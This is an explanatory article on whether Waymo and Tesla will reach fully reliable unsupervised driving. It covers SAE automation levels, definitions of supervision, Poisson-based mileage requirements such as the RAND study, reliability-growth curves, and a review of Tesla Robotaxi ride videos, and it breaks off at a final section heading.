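# Will Waymo and Tesla Both Reach Fully Reliable Self-Driving? Extrapolating from Progress So Far

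## Two companies, two routes to driving without a supervisor

A self-driving car is a car in which software does some or all of the driving. In the United States two companies dominate the argument about when such cars will need no human help. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in more than a dozen metropolitan areas. Tesla, the electric-car maker led by Elon Musk, sells its customers driving software named Full Self-Driving, or FSD, which a person has to watch the whole time. Since 2025 Tesla has also run a much smaller taxi service of its own, called Robotaxi, on the same technology. (With a small r, a robotaxi is any taxi that drives itself.)

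Waymo and Tesla both want their cars to carry people safely with no human standing by. People disagree about whether and when both will manage this at large scale, partly because of the evidence and partly because of the words they use. "Self-driving", "unsupervised" and "reliable" each have several meanings, so a forecast can come true under one meaning and fail under another.

### Who drives and who watches

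In supervised driving, the software steers, but a person must watch and take over when needed. FSD (Supervised), the version of Tesla's software that owners can buy, works this way. In unsupervised driving, nobody in the car or at a remote desk is watching and ready to prevent a crash. A Waymo taxi in Phoenix is driving unsupervised when the only person in it is a passenger in the back.

Driving can be supervised even if the human never intervenes. A Tesla owner who has not touched the wheel for a month is still supervising, so the safety of that month's driving depended on both the owner and the software.

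*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, defines the six levels usually used to grade driving automation. At Levels 0 and 1, a person does all or most of the driving. The other four levels differ as follows.

| Level | Software's part | Person's part | Where it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, corrects errors, takes over at any moment | Limited conditions | FSD (Supervised) |
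| 3 | Does all the driving | May stop watching, but must respond to an alert | Limited conditions | A feature for freeway traffic jams |
| 4 | Does all the driving and brings the car to a safe stop if something breaks | None; everyone aboard is a passenger | Limited conditions | Waymo's taxis |
| 5 | Same as Level 4 | None | Wherever a typically skilled human could drive | None in service |

A level records what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, not how well the feature does it, though people often quote levels as if they were scores. SAE International states that no complete set of tests could verify a feature's level. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 with a test driver aboard, and a Level 5 design does not drop to Level 4 because it meets one road it cannot handle. So the claim that a company "has Level 4" is, by itself, very weak evidence about how well its cars drive.

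Levels also apply to features rather than vehicles, as Newly Possible's plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* notes. The same Tesla Model Y can operate at Level 2 when its owner drives it and as a driverless taxi in Tesla's fleet.

A level doesn't specify the operating domain, meaning the places, roads, speeds, hours and weather in which a system may drive itself. (Engineers call this the "operational design domain", or ODD.) One example in the SAE document is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is the airport shuttle on its own enclosed track, which has met the definition of Level 4 for decades. Despite its lower number, a Level 3 feature that can handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is far harder to build than that shuttle.

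Operating domains can shrink as well as grow. Waymo let anyone in Dallas hail a car in August 2026, before it had begun driverless testing on the city's freeways, according to its *From the road* (2026). Three months later, after Waymo cars drove into freeway work zones, California's Department of Motor Vehicles declared "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways, as Popa's *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026) reports. It also reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market. Waymo called the restriction temporary, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026). Freeway work zones are part of what engineers call the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together cause most of the remaining failures. Each expansion of the domain adds more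 of these situations.

### The people who remain

A car with an empty driver's seat can still be supervised. Tesla opened Robotaxi in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, an employee who rides along to stop the car or take over if it makes a mistake. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site that has been scathing about Tesla's claims, called the arrangement "basically Tesla's public FSD" with the supervisor moved to the passenger seat. Electrek was right that those rides were supervised, by the definition above.

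In January 2026, Tesla began offering some Austin rides with no monitor aboard. The Drive reported, from a rider's video, that the monitors were following in separate chase cars. Those rides were unsupervised only if no one in the chase car could stop the taxi.

Staff outside a car can help it in ways that range from answering a query to steering. SAE International divides this help into two categories. "Remote assistance" covers only information and advice. In SAE's example, a driverless car stops for an object too big to drive over, and a person looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. The software still does all the driving. If the person instead brakes or steers from a distance, SAE calls this "remote driving" and does not count it as automation. The distinction matters for judging a taxi service because a company could remove staff from its cars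 and still have people driving them from desks.

An intervention is any human correction of the software while it drives. A trivial example is a Tesla owner pressing the accelerator because the car is slow to set off at an empty junction. A critical disengagement is an intervention made to prevent a dangerous or illegal act, after which the human is driving. This happens, for example, when the car is rolling towards a red light and the owner brakes and takes the wheel. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that US regulators are investigating dozens of incidents in which Teslas under partial self-driving ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. The SAE document does not define "critical disengagement", and in practice whoever keeps the log decides what counts. A nervous driver will record more of them than a relaxed one in the same car on the same road.

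### Waymo's route: no driver first, then more places

Google started its self-driving project in 2009, aiming to drive ten uninterrupted 100-mile routes in Toyota Priuses. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode through Austin in the project's Firefly, a small car with no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo calls this the first fully self-driving trip on public roads. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, began carrying members of the public in the Phoenix area in 2017, and launched a commercial service there in 2018.

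In October 2020, Waymo first let any member of the public book a ride with no employee in the car. The service covered about 50 square miles of Phoenix suburbs, according to The Robot Report's *Waymo Launches World's First Robotaxi Service Without Safety Drivers*. Going from Mahan's single ride to a public service took five years. Waymo uses the term "rider-only miles" for the distance its cars drive with no human driver or safety monitor aboard.

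Since then Waymo has mostly repeated one procedure. It maps a city's streets and drives them with trained specialists at the wheel, a stage it has announced for its first German city (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026). Then it removes the specialists, as it was doing in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver in July 2026 (Holt, *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, 2026). It offers rides first to employees or invited riders, then to people on a waiting list, then to everyone. It usually adds airports and freeways after that. The procedure has become faster. The time between the first driverless rides for the public and open access was about two years in San Francisco and six months in Dallas.

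A Waymo is useless outside the boundary, which is the obvious drawback of this approach. But rider-only miles are driven without a supervisor, so each one is direct evidence about unsupervised driving.

### Tesla's route: everywhere first, then no driver

Since 2016, Musk has been selling Tesla buyers the prospect of a car that drives them to their destination while they sleep (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Tesla delivered driver assistance instead, which it improved through software updates. In October 2020, the month Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix, Tesla gave a small group of owners a test version that steered on city streets, and over the next few years it gave many more owners access. Unlike Waymo's service, Tesla's software was not limited to particular cities. However, most European Union countries had still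 not approved even the supervised version by September 2026.

This gave Tesla an enormous range of roads to learn from, but its record is hard to interpret because each of those miles had a person in the driver's seat whose job was to catch mistakes.

Robotaxi was the first attempt to do without that person. After the Austin launch in June 2025, Musk promised repeatedly that the safety monitors would be gone by the end of the year. The first rides without one came in January 2026. In a post that InsideEVs quoted, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's self-driving programme, said the plan was to mix a few unsupervised cars into the monitored fleet and raise their share over time. By August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors, though the headline of Bonk (2026) was tentative: *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. The Miami service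 never had monitors in its cars; The Next Web's *Tesla brings its Robotaxi to Miami, and drops the safety monitor* describes a launch without them. In September Tesla put its Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, on the streets of Austin.

Tesla owners are still waiting for unsupervised driving. In October 2026 Elluswamy told shareholders that it would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, and that owners would use it by adding their cars to the fleet Tesla manages. Lambert points out that these cars would drive themselves only where Robotaxi already operates, which is mostly in small parts of cities, on low-speed routes that largely avoid highways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's taxis still carry safety drivers. Lambert says this is because a system above Level 2 would require Tesla to give data to the state's regulator. If he is right, Tesla may be keeping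 safety drivers there for reasons that have little to do with how well the software drives.

As of December 2026, Waymo carries the public with no human driver on city streets in more than a dozen metropolitan areas. It withdrew from freeways in November. Tesla sells a driving system for use on almost any road under a human driver's supervision, and it runs unsupervised taxis in small parts of six metropolitan areas. In September, its unsupervised taxi fleet was about a twentieth the size of Waymo's fleet.

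### What "full reliability" can mean

All drivers sometimes fail, and self-driving cars will too. "Fully reliable" therefore has to mean that failures of a specified kind happen no more often than a specified rate in a specified operating domain. Without all three, the claim can't be checked.

The common measure is miles per failure, the average distance between failures of a given kind. The kind must be specified because a wrong turn, a car stalled in front of a fire engine, a critical disengagement and a crash that injures someone are all failures, and the average distance differs enormously from one kind to another. Crashes at least have a common public record, because the Standing General Order from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report those that involve automated driving.

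Intuition is a poor guide to how safe a system would be without a supervisor, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system makes one error every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year will see about one such error annually, and may feel for months at a time that the car is perfect. If the same software drives 4,000 taxis, each covering 100 miles a day with nobody watching, the fleet will travel 400,000 miles and have 40 of those crashes a day.

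People use at least four thresholds for how low the rate must be, and those who say that self-driving is "solved" or "nowhere near" often have different ones in mind.

The lowest standard is to match the human benchmark, the average crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. That average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones, so most drivers on most days are safer than it suggests. A passenger who would otherwise ride with a competent, sober friend takes on more risk in a car that only equals the average.

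A second candidate is therefore the careful, sober human, which is probably what most people picture when they ask whether a car drives "as well as a person". This standard is harder to measure. Police reports may record that a driver in a crash had been drinking, but nobody logs the miles that sober, attentive people drive without incident, so analysts have to estimate their crash rate.

Some people would demand a car that drives far better than any human, with perhaps a tenth of the crashes. One reason is that the public may not tolerate less. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited by The Texas Tribune, seven in ten American adults were "not too" or "not at all" comfortable with riding in a driverless car, and matching the human record is unlikely to change their minds. Another reason is that a software fault is present in every car in a fleet at once, while a bad human driver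 affects only one car. A good crash record is not enough to satisfy regulators either. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) presents that claim alongside California's freeway ban. The claim can be true despite the ban, since a car that enters a work zone and hits nobody doesn't add to the crash count.

The most demanding threshold is the one Musk has been selling, a privately owned car that is safe enough to sleep in anywhere. A Level 4 feature can let the user sleep. In one of SAE International's examples, the user is asleep when the freeway ends, and the car must bring itself to a safe stop. Driving anywhere is harder and pushes the requirement to Level 5, or close to it. Even a Level 5 car may stop for a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road, as a person would. The definition of Level 5 uses a "typically skilled human driver" to specify where the car must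 be able to go, but it doesn't specify how rarely the car may crash.

Private ownership also makes driving without a supervisor harder. A taxi company inspects its cars, decides which trips to accept, can call the fleet in when the weather turns bad, and keeps staff ready to help a stuck car. A family car may have mud on its cameras and has no depot staff to look after it. Tesla's plan for 2027 would have owners' cars work inside a managed fleet and within its zones, so it would fall well short of this threshold even if it arrived on time and worked perfectly.

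### Three things "converge" can mean

Waymo and Tesla could converge in reliability, reach or method, and any one of these could happen without the other two. They would converge in reliability if their cars failed equally rarely, counting the same kind of failure on comparable roads. They would converge in reach if they served the same breadth of roads and places, and in method if their designs and operations grew alike.

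When Tesla mapped its Miami zone, the area covered mostly West Miami and a strip towards Doral and Sweetwater, according to Lambert. If Tesla's taxis there had as few injury crashes per mile as Waymo's do on similar streets, the two companies would have converged, but only in reliability. Waymo would still serve many times the territory and use quite different sensors.

A company could also expand its reach before it improves its reliability. Musk hopes eventually to send unsupervised software to hundreds of thousands of Teslas in an update. If he did so tomorrow, without limiting the cars to certain zones, Tesla's unsupervised reach would immediately exceed Waymo's. Its failure rate would not improve, and would very likely rise as the cars drove on harder roads without anyone to correct them.

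The two companies' methods have already partly converged. Tesla now manages its own fleet within set boundaries, city by city, with staff in the first cars and later without them. Waymo was doing all of this years earlier. Even the Cybercab's lack of a steering wheel has a precedent in the 2015 Firefly. The hardware still differs greatly, since Tesla relies on cameras while Waymo adds radar and lidar, a laser-based sensor. The similarities in how the companies run their taxis are also little evidence of how often those taxis crash.

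A company can raise its miles per failure without changing its software by avoiding the places where its cars fail. Waymo's reach shrank when it left the freeways in November, but its failure rate may well improve because its cars no longer meet the work zones that gave them trouble. Tesla's slow routes and small zones may make its figures look better in the same way. A failure rate from either company therefore means little unless we know which roads its cars drove on.

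## How many miles prove reliability, and how a trend is projected

To forecast a fleet's reliability, we need its underlying failure rate, which determines how many failures to expect in the next ten million miles. When failures are rare, the rate observed so far can be very different from the underlying rate, because the fleet may just have been lucky.

### From a count to a rate

Statisticians usually treat rare failures as a Poisson process. This model assumes that every mile carries the same small probability of failure, λ, and that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. Over N miles a fleet will then have λN failures on average, and the probability of exactly k failures is

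P(k) = e^(−λN) × (λN)^k / k!

When k = 0, the formula becomes e^(−λN). A car that fails once per million miles on average therefore has a 37% chance of driving any particular million miles without a failure. A car ten times as reliable has a 90% chance, so a million miles without a failure is only weak evidence of which car drove them.

After N miles with no failures, an upper bound on the failure rate per mile, λ, is the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−λN) = 0.05 gives λN = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Thirty million miles without a failure therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the car fails less than once per 10 million miles. The 95% means that a car with a failure rate above this bound would have less than a 5% chance of driving 30 million miles without a failure. The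 probability that this particular car's failure rate is above the bound also depends on what people had reason to believe about the car beforehand.

Once a fleet has had some failures, the same reasoning gives a lower bound on the failure rate as well as an upper one. Suppose a fleet has four crashes of some kind in 10 million miles. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the rate at which four or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which four or fewer would. Solving the Poisson formula for each gives 1.09 and 10.24 expected crashes. The best single estimate is one crash per 2.5 million miles, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 980,000 miles to one per 9.2 million. The common shortcut of taking the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root is inaccurate with so few crashes. It gives a lower end of 0.08 crashes,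 or one per 125 million miles.

| Failures counted | Exact 95% interval for the expected number | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | – |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1.5 |

(The top row has 3.7 where the rule of three has 3 because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail.)

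The precision depends on the number of failures, not directly on the number of miles, so two fleets that rarely fail are hard to compare. Suppose one company has four crashes in 10 million miles and its rival has two over the same distance. The first company's observed crash rate is twice as high. But if their true rates were equal, each of the six crashes would be as likely to fall to one company as to the other, and a split at least as uneven as four to two would occur 69% of the time.

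Failures in real driving also cluster more than the Poisson model allows, since a storm, a new district or a bad software release can cause several at once. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, measured this in California's records of test cars dropping out of self-driving mode between December 2017 and November 2019. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what a Poisson process would produce, so the margin of error should be about 1.4 times as wide. Waymo's rate had appeared to fall by 2% a month, but with the wider margin that fall could not be distinguished from no change.

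### The RAND study

The best-known application of this mathematics to self-driving cars is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously and had been in 11 crashes. The benchmark for human drivers was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

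They put the question in three ways. The easiest standard is to drive without any failure until the rate must be below the benchmark. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without failing, and C is the desired confidence, the miles needed are

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

which for rare failures is the rule of three in another form. For deaths it gives 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or 275 million miles.

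Since real cars do fail, Kalra and Paddock next asked how far a fleet must drive to estimate its failure rate to within some margin δ. The fleet must observe (1.96/δ)² failures, which is 96 for a margin of 20%. Dividing that number by the failure rate gives the miles required. This formula uses the normal approximation, which they consider adequate above 30 failures. Below that, they refer readers to the exact interval.

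Their last version asks how many miles would show that a car is better than human drivers. If humans fail at rate λ₀ and the car at a lower rate λ₁, the requirement is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 limits to 5% the risk of declaring an equal car better. The 0.842 gives a car that really is better an 80% chance of proving it. (Leaving out the second term cuts the requirement for deaths from 11 billion miles to 5 billion, but then a better car passes only half the time.)

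| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Large improvements take far fewer miles to prove than small ones, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the car's rate and the benchmark. Proving a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. By the same formula, proving that a car has half the human death rate would take a little over 1 billion miles, and proving that it has half the injury rate would take about 16 million.

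Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" through testing before release. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars would need six weeks. By the end of 2025 Waymo had logged 170.7 million rider-only miles, more than any of the injury or crash requirements in the table, so mileage is largely no longer an obstacle for injuries and ordinary crashes. It is still an obstacle for deaths, because a fleet covering 400,000 miles a day, like the hypothetical one in the previous section, would take almost two years to reach 275 million miles and about 60 years to reach 8.8 billion.

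Most of the study's caveats make reliability harder to prove. Its human benchmark covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, but a robotaxi service needs a benchmark for the streets it serves. People fail to report perhaps 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes. The benchmark also changes over time. American traffic deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer.

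### Old miles and new software

All these formulas assume a single failure rate, but a software update can change it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version that drove them. Pan and colleagues also treat evidence as expiring when the system changes, and they treat each update as a repair whose effect needs checking.

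Suppose the fleet covering 400,000 miles a day gets new software every two months, and each version is judged only on its own miles. Each version drives 24 million miles. If it has no failures, the rule of three puts its failure rate below one per 8 million miles. That is enough to show that it causes injuries less often than human drivers, who cause about one per 1.3 million miles. It cannot show the same for deaths, which occur about once per 92 million miles.

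A new release may change only a small part of the car's behaviour, though, so discarding the old miles seems wasteful. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much of the old record still counts as evidence for the new version. Its method starts from what an assessor had good reason to believe before the road tests, then makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with those beliefs.

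In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, measured in deaths per mile. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence would need 476 million miles, while RAND's method, which gives no credit for prior evidence, requires 275 million. If the company then updates the software, an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs 19 million more without a death, and one who is 80% sure needs 170 million more.

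The last figure is higher than what the original version needed because the assessor had strong direct grounds for trusting the old version but has only a comparison to go on for the new one. These numbers don't carry over to Waymo or Tesla, since they depend entirely on the assumed beliefs. They still show how steeply the required mileage rises with doubt, since a 1% doubt about one update requires 19 million miles.

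A long run of improvement does not remove that doubt either. Zhao and colleagues point out that reliability can rise over many releases even though some of them make it worse, and a trend line would not show a bad release until the failures occurred. They consider trends useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether the car now on the road is safe. Estimating when a company might reach some level of reliability is closer to planning, so trends are legitimate evidence for it, but the right curve is hard to choose.

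### Three curves for progress

In the simplest curve, miles per failure double at a fixed interval. Going from 1,000 miles per failure to 1,000,000 takes almost exactly ten doublings. That is 3.3 years if each doubling takes four months, 5 years if it takes six, and 10 years if it takes twelve. An error of a few months in the doubling time therefore moves the forecast by years.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, described a version of this curve in a 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called progress a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. He said "every single nine is the same amount of work". On ten-mile trips, 90% success means a failure about every 100 miles. Each further nine multiplies that distance by ten, so five nines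 means a failure about every million miles.

If each nine takes the same amount of work, and a company works at a steady rate, then reliability grows exponentially and the doubling curve applies. One nine is 3.3 doublings, so Karpathy's offhand guess that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there implies a doubling time of six to nine months. This is a rough guide at best, because he did not say what kind of failure he was counting. He meant the idea that each nine takes equal work as a warning against being impressed by demonstrations, but as a forecast it is more hopeful than the curve reliability engineers usually use, in which each nine takes far more work than the one before.

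That curve goes back to J. T. Duane, who in 1964 plotted the results of programmes in which engineers tested a machine, repaired whatever broke and tested again. NIST's *Duane plots*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, explains the method. After each failure, divide the total running time by the number of failures so far, and plot the result against running time with both axes logarithmic. The points tend to fall on a straight line. In miles, this means that the expected number of failures grows as a power of the distance driven:

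M(N) = a × N^(1−β)

where a is a constant and β is the slope of Duane's line. The current failure rate is the derivative of M, so current miles per failure grow in proportion to N^β. With β = 0.5, ten times the reliability takes a hundred times the cumulative miles. According to NIST, virtually all such programmes have slopes between 0.3, for a barely effective one, and 0.6, which is close to the best that engineers achieve. At 0.6 a tenfold gain takes about 46 times the miles, and at 0.3 more than 2,000 times.

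One of NIST's examples has eight failures in 1,500 hours of testing, with a slope of 0.44. The average over the whole test is 187 hours per failure, but the model estimates 333 hours per failure by the end, because the average includes the early period, when the machine failed more often. An average over years of driving will likewise understate an improving car's current reliability. Larry Crow later gave Duane's line a full statistical basis, now called the Crow-AMSAA model, which lets analysts calculate margins of error, though these are wide for short records. In NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, ten failures give an estimate of 310 hours per failure, with an 80% interval from 158 to 549. The reliability software maker ReliaSoft warns in *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* that the model is for use within one phase of testing, not across phases. A car company that redesigns its software or moves to new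 cities has arguably begun a new phase.

Doubling and the power law can give the same projection while a fleet is growing quickly. If its cumulative miles quadruple every year and β is 0.5, miles per failure double every year. When that growth slows, as it eventually must for every fleet, the power law predicts slower improvement than doubling does. That prediction may be too pessimistic, because engineers can also improve the software in simulation, so road miles may not be the right measure of effort.

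Both curves rise forever, but progress could instead level off at a floor, a failure rate that further work on the software does not reduce. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, the NASA engineer Jones found this pattern to be common after examining 14 published series of failure times, nearly all from military handbooks. The failure rate fell in ten of the series, and the other four got worse. In nine of the ten improving series, a short burst of improvement followed by a constant failure rate described the data well. The final rate across the ten averaged 17% of the initial one.

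In the longest series, with 56 failures, the cumulative failure rate had almost levelled off by the seventh failure. Yet Jones (2022), in *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, reports that Duane's method gives the series a slope of 0.28, which wrongly implies that reliability would keep improving as long as testing continued. Jones corrects the curve by adding a constant, so that failures per hour follow a × t^(−b) + c, where c is the floor on the failure rate.

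We can't tell from these old test records where the floor for a self-driving car lies. A floor could come from other drivers, such as one who brakes too late and hits a robotaxi waiting correctly at a red light. It could also come from low sun blinding a camera, or from a burst tyre. A company can lower some floors by fitting better sensors or avoiding the roads where its sensors fail. Waymo and Tesla would approach roughly the same floor on the same streets if careless human drivers set it, but they might not if sensors set it, because their sensors differ.

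### One record, three futures

A made-up example shows how similar these curves can look. A company logs only the software failures that would have caused a crash if nobody had stepped in. Its cars have driven 25,000 miles before the log begins, and their cumulative mileage then quadruples every year for four years. The table compares the number of failures logged with the number each curve would produce on average.

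| Year | Miles driven | Failures in the log | Doubling | Power law | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75,000 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 300,000 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 million | 38 | 40 | 40 | 37.0 |
| 4 | 4.8 million | 84 | 80 | 80 | 87.9 |

The doubling curve starts at 7,500 miles per failure and doubles each year. The power law has a slope of 0.5. The floor curve combines one failure per 100,000 miles that no update can remove with removable failures that start at 13 per 100,000 miles and fall by 60% a year. All three fit the log, and chance alone would typically shift the last count by about nine in either direction, so the log is no basis for preferring one curve to another.

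Now suppose the fleet stops growing and drives 4.8 million miles every year. Average miles per failure in later years would be as follows.

| Curve | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 60,000 | 120,000 | 240,000 | 960,000 | 15 million |
| Power law | 60,000 | 93,000 | 116,000 | 152,000 | 206,000 |
| Floor | 55,000 | 75,000 | 88,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

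The company reaches a million miles per failure soon after year 8 on the doubling curve, but never on the floor curve. On the power law, it needs a billion cumulative miles, which would take this fleet about two centuries. If the fleet instead kept quadrupling its cumulative mileage, the power law would match the doubling curve.

Another year of data would help distinguish the three projections. In year 5 the fleet would have about 40 failures if doubling continued, 52 under the power law and 64 if it was approaching the floor. Chance would typically move any of these counts by six to eight. A count near 40 would be strong evidence against the floor and one near 64 would be strong evidence against doubling, but the power law would be hard to rule out in either case. The comparison is easier in this example because the company counts the same kind of failure on the same roads throughout, and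 real records of human interventions are seldom that consistent.

### Why early gains can mislead

The long tail is a reason to expect early progress to slow. A simple example is hypothetical software with just two groups of faults. Ten faults are common, and each causes a failure every 10,000 miles on average. A thousand are rare, and each causes one every 10 million miles. The common faults together cause a failure every 1,000 miles and the rare faults together cause one every 10,000, so the car starts at about 900 miles per failure.

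In its first 100,000 miles, the fleet encounters each of the ten common faults about ten times. The engineers fix all ten faults, and miles per failure rise to roughly 10,000, an elevenfold improvement. Anyone extrapolating from this improvement would expect another tenfold gain soon.

That gain requires the engineers to find and fix 900 of the thousand rare faults. The chance that a given rare fault has appeared after N miles is 1 − e^(−N/10,000,000), which reaches 90% at 23 million miles. So the second gain takes about 230 times as much driving as the first, even if the engineers fix each fault the first time they see it and never introduce a new one. It takes longer because the remaining faults appear less often, not because the engineers have become slower or less able. Jones explains the diminishing returns in his test records the same way.

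There could be further groups of even rarer faults. If each group produced a tenth as many failures as the one before, from faults a thousand times rarer, every tenfold gain in reliability would take about a thousand times as many miles. That is a power law with a slope of one third, near the bottom of NIST's range. The march of nines would hold only if engineers could find rare faults without waiting for them to appear on the road, for instance in simulation, or could remove many at once with a better general model of driving.

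A company's own log can give an early warning if it records the causes of failures as well as their number. In those first 100,000 miles, the rare faults would produce about ten failures, almost certainly from ten different causes that each appear once. The number of causes seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven, estimates how often faults that nobody has seen yet will cause failures. Here the estimate is ten failures in 100,000 miles, or one per 10,000, even after the engineers have fixed every fault they know about.

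## Evidence from ride videos and personal test drives

Tesla gives outsiders little to judge its software by. *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025) noted that, as of January 2025, the company had never released its development team's internal results. Brad Templeton, a software engineer who worked on Google's car project until 2013, writes on his blog, Brad Ideas, that Tesla also heavily redacts the crash reports it files with NHTSA. However, owners and riders post hours of footage that anyone can watch.

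### Seventy-eight videos from Austin

In July 2025, soon after Robotaxi opened, the journalist Timothy B. Lee published *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis* in Understanding AI. Clips of the service's errors were spreading on social media, and Lee had shared one himself. Because short clips can easily mislead, he decided to watch as much raw footage as he could before forming an opinion. Over two weeks he watched 78 videos by pro-Tesla influencers with early access, covering nearly 100 rides and more than 16 hours of driving.

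Lee counted eight mistakes, but the driving was flawless for the vast majority of that time. The cars handled rain, darkness, construction sites and chaotic parking lots. One waited for a gap in oncoming traffic before steering wide around a parked car with its door open. Lee thought an experienced human would have managed this easily but that earlier versions of FSD might not have.

| Kind of mistake | Number | What happened |
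|---|---|---|
| Indecision | 1 | The car wavered between turning left and going straight, then went straight on, the wrong way along the opposite left-turn lane |
| Needless braking | 3 | One car slowed for no visible reason, one slowed for a police car in an adjacent parking lot, and one braked hard while driving towards the sun |
| Bad drop-off | 2 | One car let its passengers out in the middle of an intersection and blocked it for another 30 seconds; another tried to let a rider out in a left-turn lane |
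| Trouble close to other vehicles | 2 | A safety monitor stopped one car as a delivery vehicle backed up in front of it; another car's tyre touched a neighbouring car in a parking lot, and the monitor eventually took the wheel |

Lee called all eight "fairly minor". That seems right for most of them, though the very gentle touch in the parking lot was still a collision.

He also saw a Waymo in Austin slam on its brakes and jerk its wheel under an overpass. He had watched much less Waymo footage than Tesla footage, so he suggested from this one incident that Waymo might have as much trouble with phantom braking (braking for no reason) as Tesla. But one incident is far too little evidence to compare the rates, and Waymo's could have been far below Tesla's or well above it.

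Lee concluded that the launch had gone as well as anyone could have expected and that Tesla had not begun its driverless testing too soon. He did not think Tesla was ready to expand quickly. He estimated that its dozen or so cars had covered fewer than 10,000 miles, and he could not tell how much staff were helping them. He never saw one use a freeway or exceed 43 miles per hour, and he took this as a sign that Tesla was following Waymo's cautious path.

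### What 240 miles can rule out

At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, 16 hours of driving is about 240 miles. Even if Lee had seen no mistakes, by the rule of three he could have ruled out only failure rates above about one per 80 miles.

Human drivers go much further than that between crashes. In *I get and review Tesla FSD*, a 2022 post on Brad Ideas, Templeton puts the distance at 100,000 miles for a "ding", 250,000 for an insurance claim and 500,000 for a crash that involves the police. Showing from video alone that a car has dings no more often than human drivers do would take 300,000 miles without one. That is 20,000 hours of footage, or almost seven years of watching eight hours a day.

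A bad car will usually look perfect in a sample as small as Lee's. A car that dents something every 1,000 miles is a hundred times worse than a human by Templeton's figure, but has a 79% chance of driving 240 miles without a dent. Later that July, Hetzner (2025) argued in *‘Elon is gambling’* that Robotaxi still needed its monitors, citing a near-accident in which a car drove towards an oncoming train. Lee's 16 hours without a serious mistake gave no reason to expect such incidents to be rare.

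Minor mistakes, however, are common enough to give a usable rate. There were eight in 240 miles, or one per 30 miles, with a 95% interval from one per 15 to one per 70. This rate describes only the rides that these people filmed.

The forum post *Self-driving expert on statistics for Waymo, Tesla* quotes a January 2026 Forbes article in which Templeton returned to the arithmetic. He wrote that people who see 200 perfect drives in a row conclude that the car is almost there, when it is 1% of the way.

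### Karpathy's perfect ride

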